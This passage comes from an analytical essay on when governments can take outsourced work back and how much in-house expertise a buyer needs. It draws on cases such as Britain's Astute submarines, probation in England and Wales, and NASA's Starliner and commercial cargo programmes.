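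| Years the agency looks ahead | Largest yearly overcharge worth tolerating | The same, with a 5% discount rate | The same as the second column, if rebuilding costs $120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20.0 million | $24.3 million | $40.0 million |
| 10 | $7.5 million | $10.2 million | $15.0 million |
| 20 | $3.3 million | $5.7 million | $6.7 million |
| 30 | $2.1 million | $4.4 million | $4.3 million |

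The longer the horizon, the smaller the overcharge worth accepting. A minister who cares only about the next five years would accept up to 40 percent, but an agency that will need the work for 20 years should accept less than 7 percent. The risk of failure raises the threshold. If the agency has only an even chance of rebuilding successfully, and loses the whole $60 million if it fails, the ten-year threshold doubles to $15 million.

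The threshold also rises the longer the work has been outsourced. In the earlier model of expertise as a stock, an agency that kept a fifth of its work lost 22 of its 100 points in three years and 52 in ten. Suppose the $40 million for staff is the cost of replacing those 52 points, and that the cost is proportional to the loss. After three years, the agency could have rebuilt for about $37 million in total, and its threshold would have been $4.6 million a year. If it waits until the tenth year, the contractor can charge nearly $3 million a year more before reaching the threshold.

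All this assumes the agency knows it could do the job for $50 million. EPA relied on its Superfund contractors' own estimates, so it had little to compare their bills with. An agency in that position might be paying far more than its threshold without knowing it.

Williamson proposes a similar test for public policy in general. He would presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that would bring a net gain after the cost of switching. By this test, the agency in the example acts sensibly if it pays the $55 million. But part of the switching cost exists only because the agency contracted the work out, so it should have counted that cost before it signed. A contract that saves $3 million a year for ten years looks much less attractive if bringing the work back afterwards would cost $60 million. Williamson lets critics rebut the presumption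 where the obstacles to change are unfair, as when a firm has kept out competitors by predatory means.

### Cities and counties that changed their minds

Governments take work back quite often, at least locally. In *Privatization and its reverse*, Hefetz and Warner studied this in the United States by linking each local government's answers across successive national surveys. Comparing only the totals would miss most of the movement, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 100 cities contract out rubbish collection, and then 15 take it back while 15 others contract it out, the total is still 100.

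Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner found that management and monitoring problems, along with the principal–agent problem, did most to explain both new contracts and decisions to take work back in-house. This makes sense, since a manager who struggles to monitor a contractor may take the work back, while one who can monitor well may feel safe contracting out more.

Warner and Hefetz later repeated the exercise for 2002 to 2007, using an International City/County Management Association survey of 67 local services. *Insourcing and outsourcing* reports roughly as much insourcing as new outsourcing. Some of this may be noise, because an official who fills in the form differently from a predecessor can record a change that never happened. Random errors of this kind would tend to run in both directions, but they are unlikely to explain the whole result.

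In the early 1990s, Chautauqua County in New York was coming out of an economic slump, and its executive wanted to cut taxes without cutting services. According to Warner and Hefetz, in *Privatization and the Market Role of Local Government*, the county privatised some services, took back others it had privatised, and shared some with neighbouring governments to save money. It seems to have treated contracting as an ordinary management choice that it could revise.

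Researchers have since also tracked reversals in France, the Netherlands and Spain. An APPAM conference panel, *Understanding Privatization Reversals Among Local Governments in the US and Europe*, brought their work together with that of Warner and Hefetz. Some of the studies covered water or waste, and others covered all local services. The Dutch paper looked for political explanations for a growing number of reversals. A council may take a service back because its majority has changed rather than because the contractor did badly.

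These studies count decisions and do not measure how well the service ran afterwards. They also weight every service equally, so a city taking back tree pruning counts as much as one taking back its water supply.

Williamson's theory suggests that refuse collection should be among the easiest services to take back. A city can buy or lease the lorries, the outgoing contractor's crews may be glad to keep their jobs under a new employer, and residents will complain within days if nobody empties the bins. Many American cities have never contracted the work out, so there are people nearby who know how to run it. Grass cutting and street cleaning are similar. Water is harder because it needs specialised engineers and a failure can make people ill, but a city that kept ownership of its pipes and treatment works at least does not have to buy them back. Services that depend on a contractor's own software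 or designs, which are common in defence, should be the hardest to take back.

### The Astute submarines

For decades Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) did much of the design of its own nuclear submarines. Hundreds of engineers and designers in the ministry and the Royal Navy worked on the initial drawings. A shipyard, nearly always the one at Barrow in north-west England, then completed the detailed design and built the boats. About 50 MOD staff at the yard checked the result. The ministry was the "design authority", meaning it had the competence and the power to set a design's requirements and control changes to it.

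RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the MOD based largely on interviews and earlier reports, describes how the ministry made a prime contractor the design authority for the Astute class of attack submarines. It did so because the government wanted to shrink and the MOD thought the yard had made excessive profits on the previous class, the Vanguard. The ministry also adopted a policy it called "eyes on, hands off", cut its staff at the yard to four, and abolished the office that inspected finished boats. The corps of naval constructors, whose members had given the ministry much of its design competence, stopped recruiting.

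The MOD also hoped that competition would lower the price, but only VSEL had experience designing British nuclear submarines in detail. Four companies took part in the early studies, then formed two teams to bid. In June 1995 GEC Marconi, which led one team and had never designed a submarine, bought the Barrow yard from VSEL, which led the other. GEC agreed to keep the teams apart, and its original team won. In Williamson's account, the buyer usually becomes dependent after signing the contract, but GEC owned both bids 21 months before the MOD signed the Astute contract in March 1997.

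The £2.4 billion contract covered the design and the first three boats at a fixed maximum price. Both sides expected a modest update of an existing class, with new designs for only four of the 13 major systems, but ten turned out to be new or heavily modified. GEC had proposed a reserve of £451 million for unexpected problems, which the price negotiations cut to £133 million.

The MOD had assumed that its skilled people would follow the work into industry, but many retired or changed careers. The yard had lost skills too, because almost 20 years had passed since the design of the Vanguard class and employment there had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. GEC put its design team in Farnborough, near London, far from the yard's remaining submarine designers. It also adopted three-dimensional design software, which both sides expected to save labour, but the software needed extensive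 adaptation and raised costs. The ministry had handed over responsibility for the design, but no single organisation still had the skill to carry it out.

The payment terms made things worse. GEC was paid once the yard had installed certain amounts of pipe, cable and ventilation, so the yard installed them before the design was complete and later had to rip some out. By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The MOD had too few people at Barrow to foresee this. RAND doubts that the MOD could have done much even if it had known, since it had also given up the authority to intervene.

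In 2003 the ministry brought in General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, under an agreement with the US government. About 100 of the company's designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They helped set up the design software, began producing the detailed drawings and taught the yard's workers how to fit out sections of hull before joining them. An Electric Boat employee eventually became project director at BAE Systems, which had taken over GEC Marconi and the yard in 1999.

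The MOD also took back some of the responsibility it had given up. In December 2003 it dropped the maximum price and added about £430 million to the contract, while BAE Systems absorbed about £250 million of the overrun. Officials again had to approve changes to the requirements, and the MOD later had more than 30 people at Barrow. It arranged to be the design authority from the fourth boat on. Recovery was still slow and expensive. In 2009 auditors put the first boat 57 months behind schedule and the contract £1.35 billion over its original price. The boat joined the Royal Navy in August 2010.

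Outsourcing was only part of the cause. RAND attributes most of the trouble to the end of the Cold War and cuts in government spending, which left a long gap between submarine programmes. Even if the ministry had kept its own designers, they would have lost practice during that gap. Inflation and tighter nuclear safety rules also raised costs. RAND adds that decisions which look bad in hindsight may have been reasonable at the time. But it concludes that the MOD should have remained the design authority, because the ministry has to accept each submarine as safe whatever the contract says. This is convincing, since a buyer that will bear the consequences of a design gains little by giving up control of it.

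The MOD recovered the power to make decisions and enough staff to use it, but BAE Systems went on designing and building the boats. Maintenance was easier to recover. The original contract had also made the contractor responsible for supporting the first three boats in service for a few years. By 2003 the contractor was still unable or unwilling to price the risk, so the two sides dropped the clause and the MOD returned to its usual arrangements for submarine upkeep. It could do so because the dockyards had been maintaining its older submarines all along.

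### Probation in England and Wales

Probation officers supervise people who have left prison or are serving a sentence in the community. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the service in England and Wales between a public body, the National Probation Service, which kept the high-risk offenders, and new Community Rehabilitation Companies, which took the low-risk and medium-risk ones. Outside providers, most of them led by private firms, took over these companies in February 2015. The government's auditors reviewed the reform twice and judged it poor value for money. In June 2021 the government returned all supervision to a single public service.

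The return was feasible because the state had never stopped supervising offenders, so it already had trained officers, managers and procedures. The companies' staff did much the same job and could move to the public service. The state also didn't have to recover a secret design or build a factory.

The service has struggled since. The table draws on the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025).

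| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets met | 50% (8 of 16), July 2021 to March 2022 | 26% (7 of 27), 2024–25 |
| Staff with four years' experience or less | 28%, March 2021 | 38%, March 2025 |
| Offenders in the community rated high or very high risk | 12%, June 2021 | 22%, December 2024 |
| Inspected cases with an adequate assessment of the risk of harm | 60%, 2018–19 | 28%, 2024 |

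The inspection results look worst because the higher figure dates from the years when private companies did part of the work. But the inspectors changed their methods after 2021, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The list of targets also changed. The decline is probably real, because the service's own audits found problems with quality too, but it is much less clear that returning the work to public hands caused it. The pandemic left a backlog of unpaid work for offenders to complete, and early releases from crowded prisons added to the load. Only fully qualified officers may handle the growing number of high-risk cases, and in March 2025 the service had 5,636 of these officers, 1,479 short of its target.

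Even that target was probably too low. In 2022 the service recognised that it needed to check its assumptions about how long each task takes, and when it did, it found it had underestimated the staff needed to supervise offenders by about 5,400 full-time posts. The audit office concluded that the service had been running with around half the people this work required. An agency deciding whether to take work back has to know what it would cost to do the work itself, and the probation service still did not know this three years after the work returned.

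The service met its recruitment targets for trainees, but it had set them below the number it thought it needed, partly because it could not afford or train more. It then reduced the workload to match its staffing. Since April 2024 officers have generally suspended contact with offenders, except the most dangerous, in the last third of their time under supervision after prison. A year later the service started ending supervision of some lower-risk offenders after 16 weeks. It does not yet know how these changes have affected reoffending or public safety.

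The service still outsources part of the work. It awarded 138 contracts, worth at least £302 million, for help with problems such as finding housing. The contractors have become more punctual, and the quality of the larger contracts has improved. But the service does not check all the results contractors report, so it still has some of the difficulties of a weak buyer.

More recruits will help, but slowly. In July 2026 the government announced 1,300 extra trainee officers for the financial year (Civil Service World, *Probation Service launches trainee officer recruitment drive*, 2026), in addition to the 2,300 Labour had pledged since 2024 (Morning Star, *Ministers urged to prioritise probation workloads as new recruitment drive announced*). Training takes up to 27 months, so many of the new recruits will not qualify until 2028 or 2029. HM Inspectorate of Probation (2025) noted that senior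 leaders increasingly accepted that recruitment would not be enough, and it called for stability for well-trained officers instead of additional processes. In reply, HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation agency, pointed to a five-year plan for managing risk better. In August 2026 the officers' union described the probation crisis as worse than the one in prisons (Civil Service World, *Probation Service crisis is ‘worse than prisons’, union warns*, 2026). The union has an interest in saying so, but the staffing figures give it good grounds for concern.

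### Conditions for a return

In each of these cases, the government could take work back because someone had kept doing it. The probation service had kept supervising high-risk offenders. A city can usually hire its contractor's crews, and NASA has more recently converted contractors to civil servants. The MOD had to borrow designers from another country. The closer the people with the skill were to the government, the easier it was to resume the work. This also explains why the submarine's design was hard to take back while its maintenance was easy, even though both were in the same contract.

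How much the government could take back depended on who controlled the assets. Probation needed little beyond offices, case records and the authority of the courts, so the government could stop using the companies. The MOD did not own the Barrow yard or employ the design team, and it had no realistic alternative to them, so it could take back decisions but had to leave the work with the contractor.

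Both governments also took a long time to recover. The MOD could accept new submarines almost five years late because it had older ones to keep at sea. The probation service had to keep running while it trained new officers, so offenders received less supervision. A government that plans to take work back can prepare by hiring before the contract ends, though that means paying for people it does not yet need.

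Of the conditions for taking work back, a government has the least control over whether others still have the skill. Electric Boat could help the MOD in 2003 because the United States had kept designing submarines while Britain paused. If every government had bought from the same one or two firms, the MOD would have had no independent experts to ask. This problem is also relevant to the US government's attempt to drop an AI supplier.

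## How much must a buyer be able to do itself?

Britain had to borrow American designers because it had let its own submarine skills lapse. Keeping such skills also costs money, because an agency must pay staff to do work it could have bought, partly so that they can judge the work it does buy. Kelman argues in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that this spending is usually wasteful. Others reply that people who have never done technical work cannot reliably judge it.

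### Kelman's case for contract managers

In a 2001 paper, Steven Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, agrees with Kettl that the government must be a smart buyer and says agencies should treat managing contracts as one of their central skills. The Department of Energy was then spending 94 percent of its budget on contracts, and NASA 78 percent. But Kelman says a buyer needs to do only three things well, none of which requires knowing how to make the product. It must work out what it wants and how to pay for it, choose the supplier, and manage the contract.

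His main reason is that judging is easier than doing. An official can see whether a contractor has kept the grass under half an inch without knowing how to run a mowing crew. Recognising a good idea is also easier than having one, so an official can assess much of a technical proposal without being able to write it.

Kelman also distinguishes technical expertise from knowledge of the agency's own work. A tax service that hires a firm to rebuild its computers needs people who understand computers and people who understand how it audits taxpayers. Outsourcing the computer work does not threaten the knowledge of auditing, because tax officials still do audits every day. An agency loses knowledge of its own work only if it outsources a function completely and no officials use the result, as when a city contracts out all its refuse collection.

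Sometimes the buyer does need technical skill, for example to check a cost estimate. Kelman thinks it can hire that skill. It can recruit people who have spent three to five years in industry, expecting many to leave after a few years. It can also pay another contractor for advice, or ask bidders to help shape the requirements while they are still competing. Even an agency with its own experts often has to look outside for skills, because a programmer who knows an old language such as COBOL may know nothing about logistics software.

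Specialists can also make poor contract managers. Kelman describes many officials who supervise contracts as "wannabe doers dealt the short straw", who fill their time checking time cards or telling the contractor's staff how to work. He would prefer good managers who set goals, measure results and settle disputes between the contractor and the product's users.

Kelman was defending reforms he had led, and he relied partly on interviews with officials who manage contracts. But he had a good example in the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The Pentagon dropped many of its detailed specifications and much of its oversight of subcontractors, and the price fell to at most half of what firms had bid for the same item before the reforms.

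### The case for having done the work

Milward, whose work on the hollow state Kelman was answering, wrote that in some cases "producing some services is the only way to learn about the costs of production". An official who has run a laboratory knows how long a test takes and which steps people skip when they are running late. A contractor's estimate will not contain that information, and a rival contractor may have its own reasons to withhold it.

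The claim that judging is easier than doing is most plausible when the product's faults are visible. An official can compare a result with a target, but somebody first has to know which target matters. The NASA managers who accepted the Crater model's analysis of Columbia's wing had a clear answer, but they did not know the model well enough to see what was wrong with it.

According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), David Bell, Kennedy's budget director, told a congressional hearing in 1962 that a government cannot work out in advance which skills it should keep and which it can safely buy, because it learns this only as the technology develops. He therefore wanted some overlap between contracted and in-house work. His report had also warned that if the government lacked enough competence of its own, its contractors' technical advice would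 become its technical decisions.

Kelman's plan to recruit from industry would partly solve this problem. Someone who spent the last four years writing software can judge software, and if that person leaves after three years, the next recruit will bring fresher experience. The drawback is short tenure, which the Young panel criticised in Air Force space programmes. The plan also depends on industry having people it can spare who will work for government salaries.

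Both sides accept that somebody advising the buyer must understand the technology. They disagree about whether the buyer can hire that person when needed, and whether officials who have never done the work will know when to ask for advice.

### Cargo for the space station

NASA has tried something close to Kelman's approach on a large scale. As the Shuttle neared retirement, the agency helped private companies develop spacecraft to take supplies to the International Space Station, then bought deliveries from them. According to *As NASA increasingly relies on commercial space, there are some troubling signs*, SpaceX's Dragon capsule and Orbital Sciences' Cygnus spacecraft had delivered more than 100 tons over dozens of successful missions. NASA later calculated that developing similar spacecraft under its traditional contracts would have cost four to ten times as much.

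That range is wide because NASA was estimating the price of something it never bought. Even the low end is a large saving, and NASA got it without designing the spacecraft itself. The approach also suited cargo because a failed delivery loses supplies rather than lives, so NASA could let a company fly and learn from the result.

### Two crew capsules

NASA then used the same model to fly astronauts. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing for a capsule called Starliner and to SpaceX for a crewed version of Dragon. The companies would own the vehicles and NASA would buy rides.

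In a traditional programme, NASA controls the requirements well down into the design of the spacecraft, according to a May 2020 NASA presentation published by the University of Washington's space policy centre, SPARC (2020). In this programme, it controlled the higher-level requirements, such as the need to carry crews to the station and the performance of the whole system. The companies controlled the more detailed ones, and NASA had insight into their choices. This was meant to speed up decisions and hold down costs. NASA did not call either approach better and said that each suited a different type of programme.

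The table's figures come from NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal auditor. Most are from its June 2026 report, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The seat prices are from its 2019 report, *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station*.

| Measure | SpaceX Dragon | Boeing Starliner |
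|---|---|---|
| Contract value in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Estimated average price per seat, with four astronauts per flight | $55 million | $90 million |
| NASA certification to carry astronauts | 2020 | 2027 at the earliest |
| Crewed missions by June 2026 | 12 | one test flight, which returned empty |

Boeing said its price per seat was "significantly less" than $90 million but would not give a figure, according to Space Daily's *NASA overpaid Boeing by hundreds of millions of dollars*. When NASA had no spacecraft of its own, it had paid Russia as much as $90 million a seat.

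The fixed price protected NASA from most of the cost of Boeing's failures. New Space Economy puts Boeing's losses on the contract at more than $2 billion. But NASA still bore some costs. Space Daily's *Audit criticizes NASA for payments to Boeing in human spaceflight program* reported that the 2019 audit criticised up to $287 million in extra payments to Boeing as unnecessary. In 2026 the auditors questioned another $127.9 million, because NASA had authorised Boeing flights that may never take place. NASA also spent $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights that replaced Starliner's.

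### What NASA knew about Starliner

Starliner's trouble began with its first uncrewed test in December 2019, when a clock error made the capsule waste fuel and miss the station. Before a second attempt in 2021, 13 of its 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut. It reached the station in 2022 but lost some thrusters on the way. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA brought the capsule back without the astronauts, who came home on a Dragon in March 2025.

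The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, identified three root causes. NASA took a "hands-off approach" at the start. Boeing's poor systems engineering let the thrusters run outside the range for which the company had qualified them. NASA also accepted more risk because it wanted two working suppliers.

Zimmerman, in *NASA on Starliner*, quotes the report's finding that NASA had "insufficient systems knowledge" and too little data to accept a vehicle still in development as though it were a finished service. Early in the programme, NASA funded the companies through agreements that differ from ordinary procurement contracts. Under these agreements, NASA's engineers could not comment during key phases of the design, and they could not require Boeing to resolve the comments they did submit. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, told staff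 that weaknesses in Boeing's testing of its hardware "extended beyond NASA's complete understanding", according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

This is strong evidence that NASA did not know enough, but it does not show how NASA should have acquired the knowledge. The auditors found that NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator but never used it, and so did not fully analyse failures in the simulator. A good contract manager, as Kelman describes one, would have asked for the data, but NASA would still have needed someone to interpret them. Overseeing the thrusters required more engineering knowledge. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that they might overheat, and NASA agreed to fly a crew without resolving the problem. The investigators thought NASA mischaracterised how serious the heat risk was when it made this decision.

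More knowledge might not have changed that decision. People told the investigators that managers believed their programme could succeed only if Starliner launched. After the thrusters failed, some felt they had to prove the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. As with Columbia, an engineer who understood the danger would still have needed managers who were willing to listen.

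Zimmerman, a space journalist, reaches the opposite conclusion to the investigators. SpaceX had the same freedom and produced a capsule that works, so he blames Boeing and thinks NASA should simply stop buying from it. NASA would certainly lose something if it went back to controlling every design. But it learned how poor Boeing's capsule was during a flight that put two people at risk. Dropping Boeing would also leave NASA dependent on SpaceX for every American crew launch to the station, and NASA has not yet bought enough flights to staff the station until 2030.

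NASA also supervised the companies somewhat differently. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, said in 2020 that NASA "may have had a few more people looking" at SpaceX's software because the company wrote it in an unusual way, according to Inverse. Boeing used methods like NASA's own. The 2026 audit also found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and used parts that had flown before.

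This casts some doubt on Kelman's view that judging bidders on past performance reduces the need to study their technical plans. NASA gave the closest scrutiny to the supplier it trusted least, and that supplier did better. A firm's record is useful evidence, but the people who earned it may have left, and a part that worked on one spacecraft can fail on another.

The extra attention may not explain much of the difference. Quartz suggested at the time that focusing on supervision overlooked how differently the two companies engineer their spacecraft. SpaceX had also flown cargo in an earlier Dragon, so both the company and NASA were familiar with the design that preceded the crew version. After the failed 2019 flight, NASA planned to place its own people alongside Boeing's software team and reopen some safety analyses, but thruster failures still occurred in 2024.

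NASA may have had good insight into SpaceX's Dragon capsule and poor insight into Starliner. Steve Sullivan, one of the programme's chief engineers, said on NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2020) that NASA had "a high level of insight into every aspect of this design". The episode was recorded just before SpaceX's first crewed launch, and the Starliner investigation doesn't show that he was wrong about Dragon. The contract set how much the companies had to tell NASA, but NASA also chose what to examine.

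### Failures under every arrangement

Columbia, Deepwater and Starliner are famous because they went wrong. Suppose a government runs 100 outsourced projects and 20 in-house ones, and a quarter of each fail. Auditors will report on 25 outsourced failures and five in-house ones, and anyone who counts the reports will think outsourced projects are five times as likely to fail.

Kelman raises a version of this objection. He cites studies of 47 large civilian projects, such as refineries and nuclear plants, whose costs grew more on average than those of major weapons programmes in the 1960s, although the weapons were probably harder to build. So large first-time projects go over budget whoever the buyer is. But this comparison is weak evidence about outsourcing, because private companies hire contractors to build refineries too. It also dates from a time when the Pentagon had far more technical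 staff than after the cuts of the 1990s, so it could support the opposite conclusion.

Kelman also points out that aerospace and defence companies earned an average return on equity of 14 percent between 1994 and 1998, compared with 17 percent for makers of car parts and 26 percent for chemical companies. This counts against the idea that contractors routinely outwit the government for profit. It does not show that the government got good value, because a firm can waste a customer's money without keeping any of it as profit.

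Traditional contracts can also fail badly. In 2019 NASA hired Bechtel to build a mobile launch tower for its Moon rocket under a $383 million cost-reimbursement contract, with delivery due in March 2023. By the time NASA told the company to stop work in February 2026, the contract had grown by 314 percent to almost $1.6 billion, according to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. The probation service in England and Wales, meanwhile, kept struggling after the government took all its supervision back in-house.

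Case studies such as the Crater analysis can show how a loss of expertise leads to a bad decision, but not how often this happens or how much expertise would be enough to prevent it.

### What the statistics can and cannot show

Trevor Brown and Matthew Potoski, who later worked with Van Slyke on Deepwater, did much of the early statistical work on how governments manage contracts. *Managing contract performance* (Brown and Potoski 2003) used a 1997 survey of American cities and counties to study how they respond when a service is difficult to contract for. *Contracting for management* (Brown and Potoski 2006) then distinguished producing a service from managing its delivery, two tasks that critics of outsourcing tend to combine. A city that hires a firm to collect refuse may keep all the management itself or hand over part of that too. The distinction supports Kelman's argument, because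 a government can give up production and still keep its managers.

It is less clear whether governments keep these abilities. Joaquin and Greitens (2012), in *Contract Management Capacity Breakdown*, followed 537 local governments from 1997 to 2007. They found changes in some aspects of the governments' capacity to contract well, and discuss whether these changes were a decline. They also note that many scholars had studied the decision to contract out, but few had tracked governments' capacity to manage the resulting contracts.

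A link between capacity and results is harder to establish, because better-staffed agencies may take on harder work. Suppose an agency full of engineers buys satellites, and 30 percent of its contracts go wrong. With weaker staff, 50 percent would have gone wrong. Another agency has no engineers and buys office furniture, and 10 percent of its contracts go wrong. The engineers cut their agency's failure rate by two-fifths, but a simple comparison of the two agencies would make them appear to triple it. A researcher would need to compare purchases of similar difficulty, but difficulty is hard to measure from a contract database.

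Brunjes's 2016 dissertation, *Designing For Success*, comes closer to measuring results. It uses federal records of complex contracts and treats early termination as a sign of poor performance. Cost-reimbursement contracts were much more likely to end early than other types. More surprisingly, competitively awarded contracts were also much more likely to end early. Contracts held by experienced contractors were much less likely to do so. Contracts under simplified rules, which give officials wide discretion over purchases of less than $150,000, also ended early less often.

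Benjamin Brunjes takes the last result as evidence that managers use their expertise well when the rules let them. That fits Kelman's view, though small purchases may also be easier to get right. The other results could each have more than one explanation. An agency that held a competition may find it easier to drop the winner because it knows who came second. An experienced contractor may keep its contract because it does good work, or because the agency cannot manage without it. A weak buyer might end few contracts early because it does not notice the problems.

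None of these studies tests whether officials who have done the work themselves get better results than officials who have only managed it. The statistics therefore support investing in contract management but do little to settle the dispute about hands-on knowledge.

### Independent research centres

A buyer can also rely on people who have done the work but are not civil servants. The US government does this through federally funded research and development centres, such as the Aerospace Corporation. A university or nonprofit usually runs each centre under a long-term agreement with an agency. The centre can pay more than the civil service and see contractors' confidential data. In return, it generally may not compete with private firms for government work.

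That restriction makes a centre different from the outside advisers Kelman recommends. A consulting firm that reviews a satellite design may hope to work for the satellite's maker next year, or to replace it as the contractor. A research centre has less reason to flatter or undermine a contractor, although it has an interest in persuading the agency that it needs plenty of advice.

A study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (1971) divided the defence centres' work into policy studies, technical laboratories, and "general systems engineering" with technical direction. In the last role, a centre's engineers guide the contractors' technical work for the agency, much as the Air Force's own engineers would if it had enough of them.

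Some centres also build things. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs, designs and operates planetary spacecraft, so its engineers can judge a contractor's spacecraft by comparing it with their own. The example shows that whether the buyer needs people with hands-on experience is a separate question from whether those people have to be government employees, though the dispute often combines the two.

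The government still has to decide how much of this help to buy. When the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the defence centres in the 1970s, it found nine, half as many as in its previous review. They differed so much that the board could not set a common test for whether the Pentagon needed them. Someone inside the agency also has to choose the questions, understand the answers and overrule the centre when it is wrong. If nobody can, the centre in effect makes the decision, as Bell worried contractors would. The centre's advice may be less biased than a contractor's, but the agency is no better able to check it.

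### Firms that know more than they make

Private companies face the same problem when they buy parts. Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt studied it in aircraft engine makers in *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001). An engine's control system regulates things such as fuel flow. Engine makers moved from mechanical and hydraulic controls to digital electronic ones, and bought many of the components from specialist suppliers. But they kept their own engineers and research in the technologies behind those components, which the paper describes as knowing more than they made.

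Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt give two reasons why a company that assembles engines needs a working knowledge of the parts it buys from suppliers. The technologies in an engine improve at different speeds, so a new electronic part may be ready before the rest of the engine can use it. A change in one part can also affect others in ways that nobody predicted. A supplier understands its own part but is badly placed to see either problem, so the company that assembles the engine must watch for both.

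A company can safely know less about how its parts are made if the product's design is stable and the parts fit together in a standard way. A computer maker that buys memory chips to a published standard does not need to know how to etch silicon.

The engine makers oversaw control systems they no longer produced, which undercuts the strict view that a buyer must produce something to judge it. But their example supports Kelman less than it first seems to, because they relied on specialists rather than general managers. They paid for research and kept people who tested and integrated the parts, and those people stayed in practice because the companies still designed engines. An agency that buys a finished spacecraft as a service has no such work for its engineers unless it creates some. It also lacks the engine makers' commercial incentive to judge parts well, which is the risk of losing customers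 to a rival.

### When hands-on knowledge matters

Brown and colleagues asked public managers to rate 64 common local services on how easily a government can measure the quality and quantity of the result, and on how specialised the resources behind the service are. Williamson links this specialisation to lock-in. The space and defence cases suggest also considering the maturity of the technology, how the parts interact and the consequences of failure.

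| Feature of the task | Hands-on knowledge matters less when | It matters more when |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | the buyer can try the product cheaply and often | the worst conditions arise only in use |
| Market | another firm could soon take over | one or two firms can do the work |
| Technology | similar products are already on sale | nobody has yet built one |
| Parts | each part works much the same wherever it goes | a change in one part affects the others |
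| Failure | a mistake costs money the buyer can afford | a mistake can kill people or leave no substitute |

The guided bomb kit did well on the first of these because the Air Force could drop one on a test range and measure how far it missed. A failed cargo flight had mild consequences. Starliner did poorly on nearly every row, but the buyer treated it more like a mature service because the supplier was familiar.

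NASA seems to have repeated the mistake with spacesuits. In 2026 its auditors found that the way it had chosen to buy new suits was a poor fit for developing them, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA OIG*. One of the two suppliers was off the contract within two years, so NASA now depends on the other, Axiom Space.

SpaceX is developing a Moon lander for NASA. In *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin*, Turner (2026) writes that NASA's arrangement tracks the company's milestones well but gives the agency little leverage in technical disputes, such as whether astronauts must be able to fly the lander by hand. To press its case, NASA needs both engineers who can show why manual control matters and a contract that obliges SpaceX to respond.

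An agency needs to know more about some of the things it buys than about others. On Starliner, NASA could reasonably have left the seats and most of the cabin to Boeing. But it had good reason to employ people who had designed and fired thrusters, because a crew's lives depended on the thrusters and the tests before 2019 had already raised concerns.

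## Keeping and rebuilding in-house expertise

An agency that wants staff who have designed thrusters has to persuade them to stay, even when its budget is falling and a contractor offers more money. Lawmakers and regulators have tried to protect such expertise with rules on what agencies and companies may outsource. Where the rules are weak or come too late, the agency has to rebuild its expertise, as NASA began to do in 2026.

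### Work reserved for government employees

The US Congress defined inherently governmental functions in law in 1998, and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy explained how to apply the definition in Policy Letter 11-01 (2011). Some work, such as prosecuting someone for a crime, qualifies because it uses the state's sovereign powers. Other work qualifies because of the discretion involved. A government employee must make any choice between options that would commit the government, unless existing policy already narrows the choice. Deciding what to buy, awarding the contract and judging whether a contractor's costs are reasonable all qualify.

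Contractors may do work that is "closely associated" with these functions, such as drafting a specification, but the agency must supervise it more carefully and consider using its own staff. The letter calls a function "critical" if an agency needs it to stay in control of its mission. Contractors may do part of this work if the agency keeps enough capable employees of its own. In the spy satellite example, choosing the lower orbit would be inherently governmental, and drafting the paper that compared the options would be closely associated. The engineering analysis behind the paper would probably be critical.

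Only the rule on critical functions protects expertise directly. The ban on contracting out inherently governmental work protects the government's right to decide, and an official can exercise that right without understanding the decision. NASA's acceptance of the Crater analysis complied with the ban because the managers who accepted it were government employees.

Agencies mostly enforce these rules on themselves. Before it awards a service contract, an agency must state in writing that the contract includes no inherently governmental work, and it is supposed to check later that the contractor's role has not grown. But an agency short of staff has an incentive to decide that the work is safe to contract out. The letter does not specify how many employees a critical function needs, and it provides no money or posts to hire them. A rule about contracts also does little when an agency loses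 people for another reason, such as a government-wide staff cut.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, to remove most of what the law does not require. The definition of an inherently governmental function survives because it is in an act of Congress, and some extra protections for the Defense Department are also in law. The detailed examples and the written check before each contract are less secure because they rest on regulation and policy, which the executive branch can change without Congress.

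Congress dealt with lead systems integrators more bluntly. The defence act for fiscal year 2007 barred them, with some exceptions, from having a financial interest in the individual systems they would help to choose. The next year's act provided that, from October 2010, the Defense Department could not award new integrator contracts for major systems to firms that were not already doing the job. A 2010 act required the Coast Guard to stop using private integrators after a short transition.

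These limits are easier to enforce than the rule on critical functions, because an integrator's contract for a whole fleet is hard to hide from the committees that fund it. But the limits still allow other arrangements that can have the same effect. Boeing was an ordinary prime contractor on the FIA spy satellites, but the NRO gave it most of the control an integrator would have had. A ban also doesn't supply the engineers needed to replace the integrator, as the Coast Guard found when it took over Deepwater.

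### The intelligent customer at British nuclear sites

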